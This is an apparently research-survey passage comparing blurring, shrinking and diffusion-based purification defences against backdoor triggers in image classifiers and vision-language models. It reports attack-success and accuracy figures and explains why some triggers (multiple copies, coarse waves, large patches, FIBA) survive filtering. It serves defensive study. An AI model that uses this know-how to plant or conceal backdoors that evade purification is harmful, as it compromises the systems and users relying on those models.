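One alternative defence covers the spot that receives the most attention with a black patch. On CIFAR-10, it reduced clean accuracy to 73.93%, and the attack that uses a single fixed patch still succeeded 61.48% of the time. The 5×5 filter kept accuracy at 97.07% and reduced attack success to 27.53%. Another approach deletes or shuffles patches at random. On the ImageNet subset, doing both cut attack success to 34%, but also cut clean accuracy to 56.4%. Pruning did worse still. When Liu and colleagues removed 10% of the neurons in selected parts of a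 small transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.6%, while attack success fell by only 10.6%.

Yang and colleagues found something similar with their faint checkerboard: none of the 19 published defences they tried consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needs to alter only 20 training images, all of which keep their correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on clean images amounting to 5% of the data, one of the defences tested, left attack success on CIFAR-10 at 94.81%.

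On CIFAR-10, a 3×3 Gaussian filter with σ = 1 cut the attack's success rate from 95.72% to 0.67% and clean accuracy from 94.24% to 93.08%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same filter cut attack success from over 83% to 12.53% and clean accuracy from 69.94% to 67.68%. With σ = 0.5, which leaves a checkerboard pattern at about a third of its strength, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 95.97% of the time.

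This trigger is close to the easiest kind for a blur to remove, because it alternates at every pixel. A coarser version remained much more effective after the same filter. But a user who knew nothing about the attack could have chosen σ = 1 and stopped the original trigger, losing 1.2 points of accuracy on one dataset and 2.3 on the other. Many of the defences that failed require clean data or control over training.

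### Ten copies of the trigger

PASTA's backdoor responds to the trigger in almost any patch, so an attacker can insert several copies at once. With ten copies, the 3×3 filter fails on both datasets. The 5×5 filter leaves attack success on CIFAR-10 at 82.22% when the ten patches are the same in every image and at 61.32% when they vary. On the ImageNet subset, the 5×5 filter still works, leaving attack success at an average of 3.91%.

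The extra copies are only a small disadvantage to the attacker. Ten patches cover about 5% of the image, and ten equal changes in separate places are together only about 3.2 times as large as one (the square root of ten). On the ImageNet subset, the ten together would still be less than a sixth as large as the conventional patch.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the result arises because more copies make it more likely that one falls on a meaningful part of the picture, where pixels are more resilient to transformations. This can't explain what the filter does, because PASTA adds its trigger to the pixels already there. The filter therefore leaves the same trace of the trigger on a dog's face as on an empty sky, except where pixels were already at the limit of their brightness range.

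The explanation could still hold for the network, which might respond more strongly to an equally weakened trigger on the main object. In that case, a random patch, which sometimes lands on the object, should do at least as well as a fixed patch in the background. But the fixed patch did better with both filters on both datasets. Liu and colleagues don't say where it was in this test, so it may have been in the middle of the picture, where the main object often is.

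Another explanation is where the network saw the trigger during training. The fixed patch was one of the nine training positions, but a random patch is one of them less than 5% of the time. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues trained networks with a trigger only at the centre of the image and measured attack success over every patch. Average success rose from 67.01% with a weak trigger to 98.89% with one eight times as strong. If a weak trigger works in fewer places, a blurred one may too, and it would then work best where the network had learned it.

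There are at least two possible reasons why ten copies beat one. The first is that the attacker gets ten chances. After the 5×5 filter on CIFAR-10, a single random copy succeeded 18.16% of the time. If ten copies were ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.8184¹⁰, or about 87%, of images. The actual figure was 61.32%. A lower figure is expected because the attempts aren't independent. An image that the network recognises very confidently will resist the trigger in most positions. Having more chances is the part of Liu and colleagues' explanation that still holds, and it doesn't require any pixels to be resilient.

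The second possibility is that the effects of the weakened copies add up. Each copy may shift the network's output slightly towards the attacker's class, and ten together may be enough for the attack to succeed where one is not. *A4O* (2025) and Lin and colleagues both report that attack success falls as the trigger gets weaker, which makes this plausible. But both studies varied the strength of the trigger rather than the number of weakened copies, so neither tests the idea directly.

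The published figures can't distinguish between the copies of the trigger adding up and a single copy succeeding on its own. One could test this by finding images on which the blurred trigger fails in each of ten patches separately, then putting it in all ten at once. If the attack succeeded, the copies would have to be adding up.

### Ten transformations compared

A Gaussian filter is one of many ways to alter an image with little computation. Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten in *Lite-BD*, most paired with a step that roughly undoes the change. They used a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and five attacks: a patch, a faint overlay, a slight warping of the image, a wave pattern, and a reduction in the number of colour levels. For each attack, they used 100 images and their triggered copies.

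Shrinking the image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced attack success most on average. Blurring with a 5×5 Gaussian filter and then sharpening came second. Both did better than adding and removing noise, JPEG compression, elastic distortion, rotation, cropping, perspective changes, median filtering and random colour changes.

The top two are similar, because shrinking an image also smooths it. Halving an image by the usual linear interpolation replaces each block of 2×2 pixels with its average, which erases any pattern that alternates at every pixel. The success of both is some evidence that many triggers depend on fine detail. But the test used only 100 images for each attack, so the order of defences with similar results could easily change in a larger test.

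Sharpening the image after smoothing can recover moderately fine detail for the classifier while leaving the finest triggers almost erased. Miah and Bi used unsharp masking, which blurs a copy of the image and adds back the difference between the image and the copy. If the first blur leaves a share H of a pattern, sharpening at full strength with the same filter raises that to H(2 − H). A pattern at half strength returns to three quarters, but one at 1% only reaches about 2%. Sharpening also strengthens whatever is left of a coarser trigger.

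Miah and Bi built their full defence, Lite-BD, around shrinking. It shrinks the image by a random factor, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail learned from other pictures. It then runs the classifier on the result. If the label has changed, Lite-BD takes this as a sign that it has removed a trigger. If not, it splits the image into bands of spatial frequency and removes one band at a time, running the classifier after each removal. If the label never changes, it treats the image as clean and uses the original.

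They tested it on CIFAR-10 against ten attacks. These are the averages for the better of its two versions on that dataset and for three earlier defences:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Shrinking and padding | 69.6% | 36.0% | 39.0% | – |
| ZIP | 87.9% | 51.2% | 40.4% | 1.70 |
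| SampDetox (adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model) | 77.9% | 49.8% | 29.4% | 6.17 |
| Lite-BD | 88.2% | 82.1% | 7.2% | 0.05 |

Lite-BD is not a Gaussian filter, so these figures support removing fine detail in general rather than blurring in particular. They include accuracy on triggered images, which Liu and colleagues left out, and show that the classifier usually recovers the right label. Clean accuracy falls by about 5 points, much more than in the PASTA tests. One likely cause is the rule about changed labels, since it cannot distinguish a clean image that the classifier mislabels after shrinking from a triggered image that the defence has repaired.

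Shrinking accounted for most of the defence's effect, but it failed against two of the attacks. In a separate test on 1,000 images per attack, the attack success rate after shrinking alone was 4.0% for the patch, 95.3% for the wave pattern and 94.4% for a trigger that Zeng and colleagues had designed to be smooth. Adding the frequency stage lowered these rates to 1.7%, 22.6% and 11.1%. Miah and Bi attribute the wave pattern's resistance to its high-frequency components. But shrinking removes high frequencies first, so the waves were more likely too broad for it to erase.

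The size of a patch seems to matter as well. On CIFAR-10, Miah and Bi found that attacks using a 6×6 patch still succeeded 100% of the time after ZIP, whereas Yu and colleagues measured 0.9% with a 2×2 patch. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model may have reconstructed the larger patch. The initial blur would also have left more of it intact. The two studies used different networks and patch patterns, so size may not fully explain the difference.

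Miah and Bi got weaker results on other image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the same version of Lite-BD cut average attack success from 99.9% to 11.3%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. On German traffic signs, average attack success fell from 87.6% to 20.0% and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 82.6%. The patch trigger still succeeded 54.4% of the time on those signs.

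## The case that smoothing costs too much accuracy

Blurring barely reduced the accuracy of PASTA's transformer, but other classifiers have lost much more. In some tests, the filter that stopped the attack also made the classifier mislabel about half of the ordinary images. Two research teams concluded from such results that any blur strong enough to remove the trigger reduces accuracy too much, and a third recorded even larger losses. The three studies differ in their tasks and triggers, and in whether they filtered the training images or the test images.

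### A face-recognition model with an inherited backdoor

Companies often build a classifier by transfer learning. They copy a large trained network (the teacher), replace its last layer with one for their own classes, and train only the last layer or two on their own images to produce the student. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the teacher that targets a person who isn't yet one of its classes. The attacker trains the teacher so that any face with the trigger produces nearly the same internal signals as photographs of that person. The backdoor starts to work when a company adds the person to the student's classes, and it survives the company's training because the early layers stay frozen.

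In the main face-recognition test, the teacher was VGG-Face, a 16-layer network, and the student learned to recognise 65 public figures. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image, with colours computed to suit the target. The trigger worked every time, and the student recognised 91.8% of clean faces, compared with 97.4% for a student of a clean teacher.

Yao and colleagues expected the backdoor to be sensitive to blurring because backdoors built around random patterns had succeeded less than 20% of the time in a test on traffic signs. This is weak evidence because it shows only that a random pattern is hard to plant, and a well-planted one might still survive a good deal of distortion.

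They then blurred the input images with a Gaussian filter and gradually widened the window. Attack success fell faster than face-recognition accuracy, but accuracy had dropped below 65% by the time attack success was below 20%. Yao and colleagues judged that the defence lost too much accuracy to be practical.

The trigger's size may be part of the reason. A square covering 4% of an image is a fifth as wide as the image, or about 45 pixels at VGG-Face's input width of 224. A small window removes only the finest detail in such a square. If the computed pattern also had broader features, removing them took a window wide enough to blur eyes and mouths too.

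Blurring was still better than pruning, which reduced accuracy to below 11.5% before it stopped the attack. The only defence that worked well was to retrain more of the network. Attack success fell to zero whenever the student's training updated a layer earlier than the one that held the backdoor. Retraining more layers on the same small dataset also reduced accuracy, but a company that trains its own student can at least use this defence instead of blurring.

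### A trigger made of two waves

The claim that the trade-off is fundamental comes from *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022). Its attack, FTrojan, separates an image's brightness from its two colour channels and alters only the colour, because people notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. It converts the colour channels into cosine waves, strengthens one wave of medium frequency and one of high frequency by a fixed amount, and converts the result back into pixels. The resulting trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image.

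The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much a blur weakens these two waves. On a 32-pixel image, the high-frequency wave alternates at almost every pixel, and OpenCV's fixed 3×3 weights erase it almost completely. The medium-frequency wave repeats about every four pixels in each direction. It keeps about 30% of its strength after the 3×3 filter and 9% after the 5×5 filter. Wang and colleagues list window sizes without σ, so their filters may have been somewhat stronger or weaker.

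In the study preprinted as *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, researchers attacked a network with six convolutional layers by poisoning 5% of the training images. The preprint reports that the attack succeeded 99.97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.25% on German traffic signs. When the researchers applied a 3×3 Gaussian filter to the training images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.12% to 69.72% and attack success fell to 26.38%. With a 5×5 filter, accuracy fell to 53.21% and attack success to 19.48%. On the traffic signs, accuracy fell from 97.20% to 90.81% with the 3×3 filter and 89.20% with the 5×5 one, while attack success fell to 8.45% and 6.40%.

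The starting accuracies come from clean networks. The backdoored networks scored 86.05% on CIFAR-10 and 96.63% on the signs before filtering, so the attack may account for about one point of the loss on CIFAR-10 and half a point on the signs.

Wang and colleagues concluded that these filters face "a fundamental accuracy-robustness trade-off", noting that even the smallest window, 3×3, reduced accuracy substantially. But a 3×3 filter with a smaller σ is weaker. At σ = 0.5, it would remove less detail but leave about 65% of the medium-frequency wave. The traffic-sign results support the claim less well than the CIFAR-10 results, because on traffic signs the 3×3 filter lowered attack success by over 90 points and accuracy by 6.39 points.

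### Filtering only the test images

*LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) tested several published attacks and a new one built to survive blurring. It also used CIFAR-10 and poisoned 5% of the training images, but it used a deeper network, PreAct-ResNet18, and filtered images only at test time.

For the *BadNets* patch, accuracy fell from 92.02% to 66.17% with a 3×3 Gaussian filter and to 39.81% with a 5×5 one. Attack success fell from 98.78% to 15.11% and 6.88%. Six other published attacks went through the same test:

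| Attack | No filter | 3×3 Gaussian | 5×5 Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.02% / 98.78% | 66.17% / 15.11% | 39.81% / 6.88% |
| FTrojan | 92.53% / 99.82% | 67.80% / 6.47% | 45.03% / 3.25% |
| DUBA | 91.97% / 99.99% | 65.30% / 6.31% | 44.37% / 3.44% |
| Narcissus-D | 92.17% / 99.99% | 65.19% / 4.42% | 45.21% / 0.61% |
| BELT | 91.58% / 99.93% | 60.83% / 6.36% | 33.96% / 1.89% |
| HCB | 91.17% / 98.42% | 64.10% / 17.54% | 36.95% / 10.09% |
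| FIBA | 91.13% / 97.60% | 61.99% / 94.48% | 46.00% / 93.71% |

In each cell, the first figure is clean accuracy and the second is attack success. The 3×3 filter lowered the accuracy of all seven networks by 25 to 31 points, and the 5×5 filter lowered it by 45 to 58. The losses are similar even though the triggers are very different, so they probably depend mainly on how this kind of network handles blurred images.

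The filter stopped six of the attacks but not FIBA, which blends part of another picture's frequency content into the image. With the 5×5 filter, the classifier misclassifies more than half of clean images, and FIBA still succeeds 93.71% of the time. This result suggests that FIBA's trigger contains enough low-frequency content for the network to detect after a blur.

Both studies tested FTrojan on the same dataset with the same window sizes. A 3×3 filter left FTrojan's attack success at 26.38% when applied to the training images and 6.47% when applied to the test images. The studies used different networks, but the choice of which images to filter could explain much of the gap. A network trained on filtered images learns the faint remains of the trigger, then is given the trigger at full strength during testing. Lin and colleagues' opacity experiments showed that networks trained on a weak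 trigger can respond very reliably to a stronger one.

### What a wider window buys

The next table shows all three studies, again with clean accuracy first and attack success second. The last column applies the 20% threshold that Yao and colleagues used.

| Study and task | Images filtered | No filter | 3×3 | 5×5 | Accuracy once attack success is below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, faces | Test | 91.8% / 100% | – | – | Below 65% |
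| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Training | 87.12% / 99.97% | 69.72% / 26.38% | 53.21% / 19.48% | 53.21% |
| Wang and colleagues, traffic signs | Training | 97.20% / 99.25% | 90.81% / 8.45% | 89.20% / 6.40% | 90.81% |
| *LADDER*, CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | Test | 92.02% / 98.78% | 66.17% / 15.11% | 39.81% / 6.88% | 66.17% |

In three of the four rows, smoothing enough to get attack success below 20% lowers accuracy by at least 25 points, compared with about six points on the traffic signs. The first row has no figures for the two windows because Yao and colleagues show their results by window size only as a graph.

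The first step, from no filter to 3×3, has a very different effect from the second. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Task and trigger | No filter to 3×3: accuracy lost | No filter to 3×3: attack success removed | 3×3 to 5×5: accuracy lost | 3×3 to 5×5: attack success removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FTrojan, training images filtered | 17.40 | 73.59 | 16.51 | 6.90 |
| Traffic signs, FTrojan, training images filtered | 6.39 | 90.80 | 1.61 | 2.05 |
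| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch, test images filtered | 25.85 | 83.67 | 26.36 | 8.23 |

On CIFAR-10, widening the filter beyond 3×3 lowers accuracy about as much as introducing the 3×3 filter did, but reduces attack success only about a tenth as much. The 3×3 filter already stops most attacks, so a wider one can prevent few more, and it removes more of the detail the classifier needs.

The trade-off looks even worse if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images contain the BadNets patch. The 3×3 filter would prevent about 84 successful attacks and cause about 2,560 extra errors on clean images, or roughly 30 errors for each attack prevented. Widening the window to 5×5 would prevent about 8 more attacks and cause another 2,610 errors, or more than 300 for each additional attack prevented. On the traffic signs, the 3×3 filter would cause about 7 errors for each attack prevented, which an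 operator might accept if a successful attack could cause a crash.

These figures support the claim that 5×5 is a poor choice for most of these triggers, because 3×3 does nearly as well. They don't support the broader claim that every effective window lowers accuracy too much, although on CIFAR-10 even the 3×3 filter lowers it more than most users would tolerate.

### When 10% attack success means little

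On a ten-class task, an attack success rate near 10% can come from a failed classifier as well as from a successful defence. A network that ignored the image and picked a class at random would choose the attacker's class 10% of the time, with or without a trigger.

With the 5×5 filter, ordinary mistakes could account for all of the measured BadNets attack success rate of 6.88%. The network misclassifies 60.19% of clean images, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 6.7% of the images. With the 3×3 filter, the same calculation predicts 3.8%, but the measured rate is 15.11%, which suggests that the trigger still had some effect.

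This calculation assumes that the test leaves out images already in the attacker's class, "horse". Some results in *LADDER* suggest that it may have included them. After light JPEG compression, the networks attacked by FTrojan and BELT were still 88% to 89% accurate, and their attack success rates were 9.36% and 9.12%. Errors spread evenly across the classes would produce a rate of only about 1.3%, but counting correctly recognised horses would add about nine points. If the test included horses, a network that predicts each class equally often would score 10% however accurate it is, and the BadNets result with the 5×5 filter would still show no clear sign of a surviving backdoor.

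However, errors need not be evenly spread. Under the same 5×5 filter, the Narcissus-D attack succeeded only 0.61% of the time, far less than either calculation predicts, so the attacked network must rarely have classified blurred images as horses. Researchers can measure the true baseline by blurring clean images of the other nine classes and counting how many the network labels as horses.

The same reasoning doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes, the attack success rate would be 3.4% with the 3×3 filter and 5.2% with the 5×5 filter, but the measured rates were 26.38% and 19.48%. Even counting images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, the expected rate would be only 10%. Filtering weakened the backdoor but probably didn't remove it.

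Even if the 5×5 filter had removed the BadNets patch completely, the network would presumably still mislabel about 60% of the triggered images, as it does clean ones. The attacker could no longer choose the label, but one who only wanted to stop the system from recognising an object would often succeed.

### Filters that adapt to the image

A Gaussian filter treats every part of an image alike. A Wiener filter, in its usual adaptive form, blurs flat areas strongly and detailed ones weakly. For each pixel it computes the mean μ and the variance v of the brightness in the surrounding window, and compares v with an estimate n of the variance due to noise. The new value is

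μ + (x − μ)(v − n)/v

where x is the old value. If v is no greater than n, the filter uses the mean. If v is ten times n, the pixel keeps 90% of its difference from the mean.

A Wiener filter should preserve more of the detail that a classifier needs, and in *LADDER* it did to some extent. Accuracy on the BadNets network was 69.53% with a 3×3 Wiener filter and 52.18% with a 5×5 one, which is 3 and 12 points higher than with the Gaussian filters. But the attack still succeeded 88.11% and 96.43% of the time. A small patch that contrasts strongly with its surroundings raises the variance in every window that crosses its edge, so the filter preserves the edge as it would other detail. *LADDER* gives no σ or noise estimate in its comparison, and it isn't clear why the attack succeeded more often with the wider window.

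FTrojan's faint waves don't have this protection, because they add little variance in flat parts of the image and the filter can smooth them away as noise. In *LADDER*, the Wiener filters cut FTrojan's success to 10.54% and 5.28%. When Wang and colleagues filtered the training images in CIFAR-10, the 3×3 Wiener filter gave higher accuracy (70.24%) and lower attack success (9.16%) than the 3×3 Gaussian. The Wiener filter is still a risk for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, because the local contrast it preserves may belong to a patch.

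Wang and colleagues' results also weaken their claim that the trade-off is fundamental. They tried a third filter, BM3D, which finds similar blocks in different parts of an image and removes noise from them together. On CIFAR-10, its milder setting reduced accuracy by 4.78 points and lowered attack success to 15.84%. The 3×3 Gaussian filter did worse on both measures, reducing accuracy by 17.40 points and leaving attack success at 26.38%. A stronger BM3D setting reduced accuracy by another point, yet attack success rose to 19.33%, so security and accuracy don't always move in opposite directions.

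JPEG compression is another comparison because it also discards fine detail. In *LADDER*, compression at quality 90 cut FTrojan's success rate to 9.36% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while the 3×3 Gaussian filter lowered accuracy by 24.7 points. The BadNets patch still worked 97.85% of the time after compression, so compression defends against only some triggers. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports a similar result for a variant of FTrojan on traffic signs. Recompression at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate from 89.34% to 17.87% and accuracy from 97.43% to 93.08%. The study also applied Gaussian filters to training images but reports only attack success rates, which it cautions don't measure how much the filter lowers accuracy.

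Gaussian smoothing can preserve most of a model's accuracy and still fail to stop an attack. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) found that blurring the test images reduced accuracy by only about 1% but hardly affected one of its two triggers, a fixed pattern that changed pixels by at most 10 brightness steps. That result fits the view that a blur weak enough to preserve accuracy is too weak to help. But the 3×3 filter that Yang and colleagues used against their fine checkerboard stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. In *LADDER*, a Gaussian filter with the same window size caused a drop more than 20 times as large on the same dataset.

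## Why the measured loss of accuracy varies so widely

A 5×5 Gaussian filter changed the accuracy of PASTA's transformer on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.2 percentage points. In *LADDER*, a filter with the same window lowered accuracy on the same dataset by 45 to 58 points. The two results differ by a factor of more than 200, so the loss is unlikely to be inherent in blurring.

These two studies differ in the size of the images when filtered, in the type of network and how it was trained, and possibly in σ, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matter. The studies between these extremes are more useful because some of them share a dataset, an image size or a type of network.

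| Study and task | Network | Width of filtered images | Images filtered | Points of accuracy lost with a 3×3 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 224 (inferred) | Test | 0.2 at most |
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet subset | Transformer | 224 | Test | 0.8 at most |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 32 | "Preprocessing" | 1.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, 100 ImageNet classes | ResNet-18 | 224 | "Preprocessing" | 2.3 |
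| *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, traffic signs | Six convolutional layers | 32 | Training | 6.4 |
| *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, CIFAR-10 | Six convolutional layers | 32 | Training | 17.4 |
| *LADDER*, CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 32 | Test | 25 to 31 |

### Window size and image size

A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 pixels wide, so a 3-pixel window spans about 9% of its width and a 5-pixel window about 16%. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the same windows span about 1.3% and 2.2%.

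Liu and colleagues almost certainly filtered their CIFAR-10 images after enlarging them to 224 pixels, though they don't state the order. They placed the trigger in the enlarged images, so to filter at the original size, they would have had to shrink the triggered images sevenfold. Shrinking alone would have averaged away most of a fine trigger, and the attack could hardly have kept its 91% success rate after a 3×3 filter.

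Enlarging the image turns each original pixel into a block about seven pixels wide. The 3-pixel window then covers less than half an original pixel, and the 5-pixel window less than three quarters. At the original size, OpenCV's fixed 5×5 weights erase a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel. After enlargement, the same pattern repeats every 14 pixels, and about 82% of it survives the blur, according to the attenuation formula. Coarser patterns in the photograph lose even less.

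The CIFAR-10 result therefore overstates the filter's effectiveness. The enlarged photographs contain almost no detail finer than seven pixels, while the trigger can vary from one pixel to the next, so the filter can remove the trigger's fine texture while barely changing the picture. An attacker who had to submit a 32-pixel image for the system to enlarge could not use such a trigger. The ImageNet subset is a fairer test because its photographs have real detail at that scale, and the largest loss of accuracy there was still only 1.56 points.

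Image size can't be the whole explanation. Using the same network design and the same 3×3 filter at σ = 1, Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 1.2 points on 32-pixel images and 2.3 points on 224-pixel ones. If the filter window's share of the image were the only factor, accuracy should have fallen more on the smaller images. The larger images came from a harder task with 100 classes, which may account for the reversal. But the result for the small images shows that a 3×3 filter doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 25 points.

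The trade-off also persists in larger images. On a 224-pixel image, a window must be 21 pixels wide to cover the same share as a 3-pixel window on CIFAR-10, which is far wider than any Liu and colleagues tried. Yao and colleagues kept widening the window in their face-recognition test, and accuracy fell below 65% before successful attacks became rare. High resolution lets a defender remove detail that is finer than the classifier needs, but removing a trigger as coarse as the features of a face also blurs the face.

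### How strong a 3×3 filter can be

*LADDER* gives no σ for its filters, so they may have been stronger than the one Yang and colleagues used. But a larger σ only brings a 3×3 filter closer to a plain average. A plain average leaves 65% of a pattern that repeats every eight pixels, compared with 70% for a filter with σ = 1. For a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, the plain average leaves 11% and the σ = 1 filter leaves 20%.

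Those differences are small compared with the gap between the two studies' accuracy losses, which were 1.2 points in one and at least 25 in the other. Both studies used 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs and closely related 18-layer networks that were 91% to 94% accurate before filtering. Neither image size nor σ is likely to explain most of the gap.

σ matters more with a 5×5 window. The pattern that repeats every eight pixels keeps 51% of its strength at OpenCV's default σ and 23% under a plain average. Liu and colleagues' 5×5 filter may therefore have differed considerably from *LADDER*'s.

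### Sharp and soft training images

A classifier trained only on sharp photographs may do badly on blurred ones for two reasons. The blur may have removed information that the classifier needs, or the information may still be there in a form that the classifier never learned to use. Training on blurred images can fix the second problem but not the first, so only the loss caused by missing information is inherent to blurring.

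A defence can sharply reduce accuracy just by producing images unlike those the network was trained on. One defence that Miah and Bi tested shrinks each image and pads it back to its original size with a border. On German traffic signs, it cut average accuracy from 93.3% to 8.2%. Their own defence also shrinks the signs, but it enlarges them again instead of padding them, and it kept accuracy at 82.6%. Lost detail therefore can't explain most of the drop, which more likely happened because the network had never seen small signs inside a border.

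The same study suggests that a good deal of information survives the removal of fine detail. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the better version of Lite-BD recovered the right label for 91.1% of triggered images, compared with 95.0% accuracy on untouched clean ones. The super-resolution network receives only a shrunken copy of each photograph, so that copy must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

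*ZeroPur* (2024) comes closest to a controlled test of training. It describes a defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network that has no backdoor, and the defence relies on blurring. The tests applied a 3×3 blurring operator to CIFAR-10 with networks trained under three levels of augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images:

| Network | Plain training | Basic augmentation | Strong augmentation |
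|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.04% | 92.34% | 90.90% |
| WRN-28-10, a wider and deeper network | 91.22% | 91.81% | 90.65% |

With the same operator, ResNet-18's accuracy differed by about ten points between training recipes. Tolerance of blur doesn't account for all of that difference, because augmentation usually makes a network more accurate on sharp images too, and the accuracies may also reflect later steps of the defence. But the larger network hardly benefited from augmentation, so a defender can't predict the loss from the filter and the dataset alone.

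Training would also naturally explain the gap between *LADDER* and Yang and colleagues, but it is unclear which images Yang and colleagues filtered. *LADDER* blurred only the test images. Yang and colleagues call their filter a "low-pass preprocessing defense", which could mean filtering the test images alone or both the training and test images. Their coarser checkerboard remained effective after the σ = 1 filter, which leaves only a fifth of its strength. That is easier to understand if the network had learned the weakened pattern during training, but it is weak evidence that they filtered both sets because they had also poisoned more images in that test.

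The claim of a fundamental trade-off is similarly uncertain. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* mentions filtering the training images but doesn't specify whether the researchers also filtered the test images. If they tested on sharp images, as the wording suggests, the network trained on blurred images and classified sharp ones, which is the reverse of the usual mismatch. The loss of 17.4 points is then weak evidence that the blur removed information the network needed. It would be much better evidence if they filtered both sets, because the network would have trained on the same kind of image it later classified.

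### Convolutional networks and transformers

In the first table, transformers lose the least accuracy and convolutional networks lose the most. The architecture may explain this, because the first filters in a convolutional network usually compare neighbouring pixels, and a blur reduces the differences between them.

A transformer's design does not prevent it from using fine detail. A 16×16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, and ViT-Base converts them into another 768 numbers in a single linear step. It can therefore keep every difference between neighbouring pixels if this reduces its training loss.

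Yang and colleagues' attack is an indirect test, because its trigger is the finest pattern an image can hold. They poisoned 20 CIFAR-10 images and trained six networks from scratch. The attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on the four convolutional networks, but only 50.23% and 35.77% on the two transformers, which were also less accurate on clean images. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn both the task and the trigger.

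The difference between convolutional networks and transformers nearly disappeared when the networks had already been trained on the full ImageNet collection. After fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet classes with 520 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 82.13% of the time on the convolutional ResNet-50, 84.51% on the convolutional ConvNeXt-S, and 79.21% on the transformer Swin-T. A well-trained transformer apparently learns a pixel-level pattern almost as readily as a convolutional network does. Learning such a trigger isn't the same as relying on fine detail to recognise a horse, but the result gives little support to the idea that transformers are naturally insensitive to fine detail.

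Liu and colleagues also started from pretrained transformers. For CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned them on photographs enlarged sevenfold, which are already soft. Their network had therefore learned to classify images without fine detail, and slightly blurred images were similar to those it was trained on. Image size and training may be enough to explain that result, regardless of architecture. Testing this would require training both kinds of network on the same images at the same size, with and without blur, which none of these studies did.

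### What the classifier has to tell apart

The two experiments in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* used the same network design, image size, filter windows and attack, and presumably the same procedure. Yet a 5×5 filter lowered accuracy by 33.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.0 on German traffic signs. The number of classes can't explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes while the traffic signs have 43.

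The more plausible reason is that datasets differ in the features that distinguish their classes. Traffic signs have bold shapes and a few strong colours so that drivers can read them from a distance. A cat and a dog in a 32-pixel photograph may have the same outline and colour, and differ mainly in details a few pixels wide.

Miah and Bi found the same ordering with ZIP, a defence that blurs each image and then restores it. Average clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points on traffic signs, 5.4 on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 on the small clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. They used a different network for the signs, so this comparison is less controlled than the other one.

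Face recognition is probably one of the tasks that depend most on fine detail. *Mask and Restore* reports low accuracy on faces after DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. The paper attributes this to the model changing the fine features that identify a person. Such changes may make one person look like another, even when they are too small to make a face look like a different kind of object.

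### Restoring the image after blurring

If accuracy falls partly because the classifier isn't used to blurred images, a defender who can't retrain it might instead make the blurred image look sharp again. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), which Shi, Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this. "Zero-shot" means that the defender needs no examples of the trigger. Yu and colleagues still used ZIP as a baseline in late 2026.

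According to *BDFirewall*, ZIP first damages the image by removing its colour and blurring it with average pooling, which replaces small blocks of pixels with their mean. Average pooling is cruder than a Gaussian filter but has much the same effect on a fine trigger, because a pattern that alternates evenly within a block cancels out in the mean.

A diffusion model then repairs the damage. It has learned from a large collection of pictures to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. ZIP uses the damaged image to guide this process, so the result keeps the original's broad layout while the model adds new colour and detail. The classifier receives a sharp picture, and nothing guides the model to recreate a trigger that the blur has erased.

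A trigger that survives the blur, however, becomes part of the guide, and the model may restore it along with everything else. Miah and Bi suspected this when ZIP failed against their 6×6 patch. *BadToken* (2025) reports that this happened with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Patch triggers in particular kept most of the features that activate the backdoor and remained recognisable after ZIP processed the image.

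SampDetox, published in 2024, damages the image with noise instead of blur. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe its two stages in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. It first adds light noise to the whole image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which should also remove faint triggers. It then uses structural similarity to find regions that may hold a visible trigger, adds much heavier noise there, and has the model redraw them.

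Noise affects coarse patterns as well as fine ones, while a blur lets the coarse ones through. SampDetox should therefore do better than ZIP against faint but broad triggers. Attack success in Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 tests fits that expectation:

| Trigger | After ZIP | After SampDetox |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch | 100% | 98.8% |
| Clean-label attack | 100% | 93.8% |
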